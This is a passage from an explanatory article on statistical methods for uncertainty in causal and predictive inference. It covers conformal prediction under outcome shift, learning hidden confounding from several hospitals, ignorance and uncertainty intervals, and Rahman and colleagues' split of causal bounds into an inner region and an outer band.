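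They measure the change in outcomes by a divergence, usually Kullback–Leibler. Suppose an interval covers a share β of outcomes under the old relationship. The lowest share z that it could cover under the new one satisfies

z log(z/β) + (1 − z) log((1 − z)/(1 − β)) = ρ

For ρ = 0.01 and z = 0.9, β is 0.937, so the method takes the 93.7th percentile of the reweighted errors instead of the 90th.

Ai and Ren's simulation has this amount of outcome shift. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and errors larger than 1.86 become 1.59 times as common, rising from 6.3% of cases to 10%. With a perfect model, the ordinary interval of ±1.645 would cover 86.4% of the new cases, and ±1.86 would cover 90%. In 100 runs with 2,000 training and 2,000 test cases each, ordinary and reweighted conformal prediction both covered less than 90%. Ai and Ren's method covered almost exactly 90% when they set ρ to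 its true value, and stayed reasonably close when they set it too high.

In the simulation, an older method that puts both shifts under one limit often gave infinite intervals. At the highest level of covariate shift, the change in features alone has a divergence of 0.64. Adding the 0.01 for outcomes gives a limit of 0.65, which requires the 99.994th percentile of the calibration errors. Estimating that percentile takes about 17,000 errors, but the simulation had only 1,000. Separating the two shifts avoids widening the intervals to cover a worst case that the features already rule out.

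The guarantee holds only if every kind of patient at the new hospital also occurs in the training data, ρ is large enough, and the weights are accurate. A second version of the method is less sensitive to errors in the weights if the analyst can also estimate the distribution of the model's errors well. As with Γ, the analyst can't determine ρ from the old records. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a few labelled cases at the new hospital, or reporting intervals for a range of ρ values.

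Hidden confounding fits the same scheme, because outcomes with treatment may be distributed differently among the untreated than among the treated. Here ρ limits an average over the hidden factor, whereas Γ limits its extreme. But if the new hospital also has better nursing, a single ρ has to cover both confounding and nursing, and the interval doesn't show how much of its width is due to each.

### Learning the confounding from several hospitals

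Unlike worst-case methods, the approach in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) estimates the confounding, by assuming that it works the same way everywhere.

For example, suppose doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, and nobody records severity. Within each hospital, patients whose dose is 10 milligrams higher have blood pressure 2 points higher. But hospitals whose average dose is 10 milligrams higher have average blood pressure 5 points lower. If severity has the same distribution and the same effect on doses in every hospital, comparing hospitals gives the drug's effect, −5 points. Comparing patients within a hospital gives that effect plus confounding, so confounding contributes +7 points.

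Suppose the average dose at a new hospital is 20 milligrams higher than at one of the old ones. A regression fitted to the old hospital's patients predicts that average blood pressure will be 4 points higher at the new hospital, but it will actually be 10 points lower. García Meixide and Ríos Insua's model predicts this drop correctly from the doses at the new hospital, without any outcomes from it. Its predictions for individuals still use the confounding, since a patient on an unusually high dose for that hospital is probably sicker than average.

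The model is Bayesian and assumes that:

- outcomes depend linearly on the features;
- the hidden factors have the same covariance with the features in every hospital;
- the hospital affects outcomes only through the features;
- average features differ enough between hospitals. With p features and an intercept, the model needs at least p + 1 hospitals.

If the averages are too similar, the data can't separate the drug's effect from confounding, and the estimates move towards the analyst's prior.

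In simulations with 2, 5 or 10 features and 200 to 2,000 cases, the model's 95% intervals covered between 90% and 96% of new outcomes, compared with 80% to 91% for ordinary regression. With 10 features and 2,000 cases, the figures were 95% and 80%. The simulated data met the model's assumptions, so these results mainly show that the calculation works. A test on real data is more encouraging. The researchers trained the model on people from Spain's coastal provinces, hid their sex, cholesterol and glucose levels, and predicted body mass index in Madrid, where the intervals covered 95% of people. However, they tested only one destination and leave open whether the intervals have a guarantee like that of conformal prediction. The hospital with better nursing would break the third assumption, because nursing changes outcomes without changing any recorded feature.

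### Coverage and usefulness

An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome, so coverage alone does not make an interval useful. Memmesheimer and colleagues reviewed eleven conformal methods for treatment effects and found recurring complaints that the intervals are too wide. It can help to estimate the weights directly from randomised trial data, as one of those methods does, instead of assuming a limit Γ on confounding. But even perfect weights would not remove the noise in the outcome, which only better features can reduce.

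The average effect is usually the better guide for a decision about all patients with features x. If the drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points on average, an interval of −49 to +29 for each individual is no reason to withhold it. A guarantee about individuals is more useful when a particular outcome would be disastrous and is rare enough to rule out.

Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, consider this case with death as the example. Their method handles only confounders that the hospital has recorded, and only variables with finitely many values. It estimates the risk of death with treatment in each group, adding 1 to every count as a precaution, then averages the estimates, weighted by group size. If the average is at most 1/α, the hospital may predict survival, and the probability of a wrong prediction is at most 1/α.

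In the frailty example with 2,000 patients, suppose the hospital did record frailty and that none of the 750 robust and 250 frail patients it treated died. The estimated risk is about 0.5 × (1/751 + 1/251), or 0.27%. This is below 1%, so at α = 100 the hospital can predict that the next treated patient will survive, with at most a 1% chance of error. If frailty is missing from the records, this guarantee no longer holds. The hospital may have seen no deaths among the frail only because of the 250 frail patients its doctors chose to treat, and it cannot check how many frail patients it treated.

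## Splitting an interval into what more samples can and cannot remove

A hospital with a wide interval for a treatment effect can collect the same data on more patients or start recording something new, such as frailty. To choose, it needs to know how much each would narrow the interval. Survey statisticians worked on a simpler version of this choice in the 1990s, for studies where some people didn't respond.

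### Ignorance and imprecision

In 1996 a study of HIV near Nairobi collected blood samples from 787 pregnant women. Of the tests, 52 were positive, 699 were negative and 36 gave no result. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis*, use these data to separate two kinds of uncertainty about the true rate:

- Ignorance comes from the missing results. If none of the 36 women had HIV, the rate in the sample was 52/787, or 6.6%. If all of them did, it was 88/787, or 11.2%.
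- Imprecision comes from the finite sample. Another 787 women would have given somewhat different counts.

Write a for the share of positive tests and m for the share of missing ones. The true rate lies between a and a + m. Goetghebeur, Molenberghs and Kenward (1999), in *Sense and sensitivity when intended data are missing*, define the ignorance interval as the range that would remain with an infinitely large sample. In a real sample both ends are estimates, so they widen the interval by a multiple c of the standard errors (SE):

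a − c · SE(a) to (a + m) + c · SE(a + m)

They call the result an uncertainty interval. As the sample grows, the standard errors shrink to zero and the uncertainty interval contracts to the ignorance interval. In the Kenyan study, the estimated ignorance interval is 6.6% to 11.2%, and the 95% uncertainty interval is about 5.2% to 13.0%.

The multiple c is 1.645 here instead of the usual 1.96. When the ignorance interval is wide, a true rate near its lower end is in practice never above the upper limit, so only an error on one side can exclude it. Other values of c suit other goals. Doctors in the study thought that at most a quarter of the women without a result had HIV, an assumption that plays the same part as a limit on Γ. It narrows the estimated ignorance interval to between 6.6% and 7.8%, and Vansteelandt and colleagues then give three 95% uncertainty intervals:

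| Type | What it should contain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The true rate, with at least 95% probability | 5.2% to 9.2% |
| Strong | The whole ignorance interval, with at least 95% probability | 4.9% to 9.5% |
| Weak | 95% of the ignorance interval, on average | 5.9% to 9.0% |

Vansteelandt and colleagues suggest using the distinction to decide whether to enlarge the sample or chase up missing results. Without the doctors' assumption, testing unlimited numbers of women with the same share of missing results would still leave an interval 4.6 percentage points wide. Getting results for the 36 women would leave only imprecision, with an ordinary 95% interval about 3.5 to 4.4 points wide. So 36 follow-up tests would narrow the interval more than any number of new participants. *More Data or Better Data* (Dominitz and Manski, 2017) treats such choices as a decision problem in which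 researchers divide a budget between different ways of sampling.

An ordinary confidence interval covers only imprecision, so it can be badly misleading. Four weeks before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, a survey asked 2,074 people whether they would attend and how they would vote. Many left questions unanswered. The share in favour is 69.4% if every unclear answer counts as a no, and 90.5% if every one counts as a yes. The actual result was 88.5%. Goetghebeur and colleagues compared four models of why people hadn't answered. The models fitted the data equally well, but their estimates were 75.3%, 77.4%, 82.2% and 86.6%, and all four confidence intervals missed the actual result, one narrowly. Dropping people with incomplete answers gave 92.8%, which is higher than any way of filling in the missing answers could produce.

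The same distinction applies to treatment effects, where the missing data are the potential outcomes that never occurred. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that such identification problems, which larger samples do not remove, are often a bigger difficulty than statistical imprecision.

### The inner region and the outer band

An uncertainty interval is an outer limit. A strong one probably contains the whole ignorance interval, but some of the values inside it may disappear as data accumulate. Rahman and colleagues add an inner limit, made up of values that probably won't disappear. (The ICML 2026 conference lists the work under an earlier title, *Decomposing Epistemic Uncertainty for Causal Decision Making*.) Their reasoning goes as follows:

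1. Take every data distribution P that is compatible with the sample. Together these form a confidence set, built to contain the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.
2. For each P, find the range of effects that hidden confounding allows, from L(P) to U(P).
3. Values that lie in all of these ranges form the inner region, which Rahman and colleagues call nonID uncertainty, for "non-identifiable".
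4. Values that lie in some ranges but not others form the outer band, which they call sample uncertainty.

Rahman and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, instead of using Γ. They allow hidden confounding of any strength wherever the graph includes it. The reasoning also works for other bounds, including the sharp bounds for a given Γ.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients with features x, and knows that doctors treat half of such patients. It computes a 97.5% interval for each recovery rate, so that both are right with a probability of about 95% or more. The intervals are 56.5% to 63.5% with treatment and 36.5% to 43.5% without. Each pair of rates within them has its own sharp bounds. At Γ = 2, the bounds for 60% and 40% are −0.10 and 0.40. Over all the pairs, four quantities describe the result:

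| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest lower limit | smallest L(P) in the confidence set | −0.15 |
| Highest lower limit | largest L(P) | −0.05 |
| Lowest upper limit | smallest U(P) | 0.35 |
| Highest upper limit | largest U(P) | 0.45 |

The inner region runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit, here −0.05 to 0.35. The outer band consists of −0.15 to −0.05 and 0.35 to 0.45. If the highest lower limit is above the lowest upper limit, the ranges share no value and the inner region is empty.

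### Decide, observe or collect

Rahman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the inner region lies inside the range that unlimited records would leave. The inner region is the intersection of the ranges for every distribution in the confidence set, so if the set contains the true distribution, the inner region lies inside that distribution's range. In that case, if the inner region has zero in its interior, the true range does too, and even unlimited records of the same kind would not show whether the treatment helps or harms.

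This leads to a rule with three possible outcomes:

1. Decide. If the lowest lower limit is above zero, treat. If the highest upper limit is below zero, don't.
2. Observe. If zero lies inside the inner region, record new variables or run a trial.
3. Collect. Otherwise, gather more records of the same kind.

Here is how the rule works for patients with features x at two sample sizes and two assumed limits on confounding:

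| Γ | Patients per group | Inner region | Outer limits | Advice | Range with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 200 | Empty | −0.04 to 0.41 | Collect | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 1.2 | 1,000 | About 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.33 | Treat | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.03 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.52 | Collect | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 1,000 | −0.05 to 0.35 | −0.15 to 0.45 | Observe | −0.10 to 0.40 |

With 200 patients per group, the advice is to collect more records at either value of Γ. A larger sample settles the decision at Γ = 1.2 but can't at Γ = 2, because the true range there includes zero. The inner region of 0.03 to 0.28 excluded zero only because it contains just the values shared by the ranges of every distribution compatible with the sample, and a small sample is compatible with many. The true range is guaranteed to contain the inner region but may still extend below zero, so the hospital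 can't tell whether its uncertainty comes from the sample or from confounding.

The label "sample uncertainty" therefore overstates how much of the outer band more data can remove. Rahman and colleagues prove that more data can shrink the band in some cases, but they don't prove that it would remove any particular value. At Γ = 2 and 200 patients per group, the outer band includes an effect of −0.05, which no amount of data would rule out.

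They recommend collecting more records in unclear cases because they assume that new variables are harder to obtain. A hospital that could easily add a frailty score to its admission form might prefer to do that first.

### What an instrument adds

The new variable doesn't have to be the hidden confounder. Rahman and colleagues suggest an instrument, which is a variable associated with treatment that meets two conditions. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, describe them like this:

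- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment, if at all.
- Exchangeability: patients with different values of the instrument are comparable at the outset.

Their clearest example is the random assignment in a double-blind trial where some patients don't take what they were assigned. Outside trials, researchers have proposed calendar time, geography, genetic variants and doctors' preferences as instruments.

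The earlier example of two randomly assigned doctors, who gave the drug to 95% and 5% of their patients, fits the definition. Adjusting for the doctor only made the estimate less precise, but the doctor is very useful as an instrument. Suppose that with either doctor, 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones recover:

1. Of the first doctor's patients, 57% received the drug and recovered. The 5% who didn't receive it might all have recovered with it, or none might have. If everyone got the drug, between 57% and 62% would recover.
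2. Of the second doctor's patients, 38% went without the drug and recovered. By the same reasoning, between 38% and 43% would recover if nobody got it.
3. Chance decided who saw which doctor, so both results apply to all patients. The effect lies between 0.57 − 0.43 and 0.62 − 0.38, or from 0.14 to 0.24.

The instrument narrows the range from a width of 1 to 0.10 without restricting how the doctors chose whom to treat. Swanson and colleagues show that, in general, the width is at most the share treated in the group with less treatment plus the share untreated in the other group. If the doctors had treated 60% and 40% of their patients, the range would be −0.28 to 0.52, and the hospital still couldn't decide.

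The data can sometimes refute the two conditions but can't confirm them. If the first doctor's patients also get better nursing, the exclusion condition fails and the narrow range may be wrong. An instrument also usually gives only a range. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues point out in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) that getting a single number for the average effect requires strong further assumptions that data can't test.

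### A simulated sequence of decisions

Rahman and colleagues simulated a yes-or-no treatment and outcome with a hidden confounder, two possible instruments and a true effect of 0.236. They began with 1,000 records and no instrument:

| Data | Standard bounds | Inner region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 records, no instrument | −0.35 to 0.64 | −0.26 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 records, one instrument | −0.19 to 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.44 |

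In the first row, zero lies inside the inner region, so the advice is to observe new variables. That advice was predictable, because Manski's bounds, which apply when there is no instrument and no limit on confounding, always include zero. The method is more useful when an instrument or another assumption makes a decision possible.

In the second row, the inner region excludes zero, which leaves the source of the uncertainty unclear. The change in the inner region also overstates the instrument's effect. The instrument narrowed the standard bounds by 0.24, from 0.99 to 0.75, while the inner region shrank by 0.40, from 0.82 to 0.42. Part of that shrinkage occurs because adding a variable spreads the same 1,000 records over more combinations of values, which makes each probability less certain.

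The rule as written would have called for more records at this point, but the researchers added the second instrument instead, which was probably the better choice. In a later test, apparently on the same simulated system, bounds from the first instrument alone had an inner region of −0.16 to 0.52, which includes zero. Collecting more records with only that instrument would then have led only to the advice to observe another variable.

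With both instruments, collecting more records did settle whether to treat. The outer limits were −0.08 to 0.52 with 3,000 records, 0.004 to 0.43 with 8,000 and 0.04 to 0.39 with 16,000, so the advice changed from collecting more records to treating.

The decision also depended on the confidence level. In a run with 10,000 records, the lower outer limit was −0.02 at 95% confidence and 0.02 at 90%. Rahman and colleagues say that with a fixed sample, one has to lower the confidence level to find the best action. An analyst who does this after seeing the result weakens the guarantee, which assumes α was chosen beforehand. Repeating the procedure after each new batch of data also weakens it, because each round has a chance of up to α that the confidence set misses the truth, and the chance of at least one miss over several rounds can be larger than α.

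### Children and mothers' work

The researchers also analysed about 92,000 family records that Angrist and Evans had used in 1996 to study whether having more than two children affects a mother's employment. They compared the share of mothers who would work if all had more than two children with the share who actually work, so the latter was the decision point instead of zero. Without an instrument, the results were:

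| Records | Inner region | Total width of the outer band |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 92,000 | 0.14 to 0.87 | 0.04 |

The decision point was inside the inner region with both 1,000 and 92,000 records. The extra 91,000 records removed most of the outer band but did not bring the decision any closer, and the smaller sample was already enough to predict this. The inner region also grew to include values between 0.14 and 0.20, which more data probably can't remove.

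Following Angrist and Evans, Rahman and colleagues used whether the first two children were the same sex as an instrument. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child, and chance determines a child's sex. The exclusion condition is less certain. Two children of the same sex might, for example, share clothes and a bedroom for longer, and the savings could affect whether their mother works.

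With 1,000 records, the instrument narrowed the inner region to between 0.32 and 0.77, which still included the decision point. For the difference between having more than two children and having two, the inner region was −0.57 to 0.36 with all 92,000 records and no instrument. It was −0.33 to 0.22 with 2,000 records and the instrument. That comparison overstates the instrument's contribution, because a smaller sample also shrinks the inner region.

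Rahman and colleagues say their bounds suggest that having more than two children lowers the chance of working, in agreement with Angrist and Evans, who found a drop of 12.1 percentage points. The bounds include that figure but also allow an increase of 22 points, so they do not establish the direction of the effect. Angrist and Evans got a single number from the same instrument by making stronger assumptions.

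### Why bootstrapping the bounds isn't enough

A more familiar way to account for sampling error is to bootstrap the bounds, as Jesson and colleagues did in 2022, and report a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper ones. For the 2,000 patients with features x at Γ = 2, this gives roughly −0.13 to 0.43, a little wider than the estimated bounds of −0.10 to 0.40. But these endpoints don't show whether more records could make the interval exclude zero.

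The resamples do contain some of that information. The analyst could also report a high percentile of the lower limits and a low percentile of the upper ones. Here those would be about −0.07 and 0.37, close to the inner region of −0.05 to 0.35. An analyst can also split the joint interval of 2021 into two parts, but its allowance for sampling error is based on disagreement between networks, whereas Rahman and colleagues' inner region has a stated probability.

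Rahman and colleagues' second simulation had no hidden confounders and a true effect of 0.06. With 1,000 records, two matching methods gave bootstrap intervals of about −0.46 to 0.40, which would also be typical of strong hidden confounding. Some other bootstrap intervals missed the true effect, as did a neural-network method whose bounds were 0.018 to 0.025. Rahman and colleagues' outer limits were −0.14 and 0.20, with no inner region, so the advice was to collect more samples. With 3,000 records, the limits narrowed to −0.09 and 0.11. The advice was right, but a researcher who trusts a graph without hidden confounders already knows that the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample.

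### Where the advice can go wrong

The most serious limitation is that the method assumes the causal graph is correct. Suppose the hospital's graph leaves out frailty. Each data distribution then allows only one effect, the difference between the two recovery rates, so confounding no longer adds width. With 1,000 patients per group, the outer limits would be 0.13 and 0.27, and the advice would be to treat, even if the true effect is zero. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the danger of missing arrows, but their test of wrong graphs added arrows, which is the safer error. The outer limits were 0.01 and 0.41 with the correct graph. The added arrows widened them to as much as −0.35 and 0.67, and the wider limits still contained the correct ones.

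The confidence set is deliberately cautious, which makes the inner region too small and can delay the advice to observe. Rahman and colleagues calculate how many records are enough to make the inner region non-empty:

n > 8Λ² ln(2m/α) / w²

Here w is the width of the true range, m is the number of combinations of values the variables can take, and Λ is how fast the ends of the range move as the data distribution changes. With Λ = 1, m = 4 and α = 0.05, a range 0.5 wide needs about 160 records, and one 0.1 wide needs about 4,100. But a hospital doesn't know w in advance, and a non-empty inner region might not contain zero.

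The computation adds its own errors. There are far too many possible distributions to check, so the researchers try about 100 to 200 and train neural networks to find the range for each. Leaving out distributions makes the inner region too large, so the hospital might stop collecting samples too early. It also makes the outer limits too narrow, so the hospital might choose a treatment too soon. The outer limits are also too narrow if the networks don't find the true extremes.

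In the worst case, computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. The largest test had 18 yes-or-no variables, which have 262,144 possible combinations. The researchers kept about 400 of these and redistributed the probability of the rest. Even then, evaluating the candidate distributions took six or seven hours on workstations with two graphics cards. The outer limits contained the true effect and excluded zero, which is encouraging for graphs of that size. All variables must be discrete, so a hospital would need to divide age or blood pressure into bands.

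Poor overlap can lead to the wrong advice too. If nobody with features x received the drug, Rahman and colleagues let the unknown recovery rate be anything from 0 to 1. In a graph without hidden confounders, all the resulting width falls in the outer band, so the advice is to collect more records. That advice fails if a rule forbids giving these patients the drug, because the uncertainty is then what Young calls mechanism-reducible.

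The method also doesn't address distribution shift. Every candidate in the confidence set describes the hospital that produced the records, so the true effect at the second hospital, where nursing is better, can lie beyond the outer limits.
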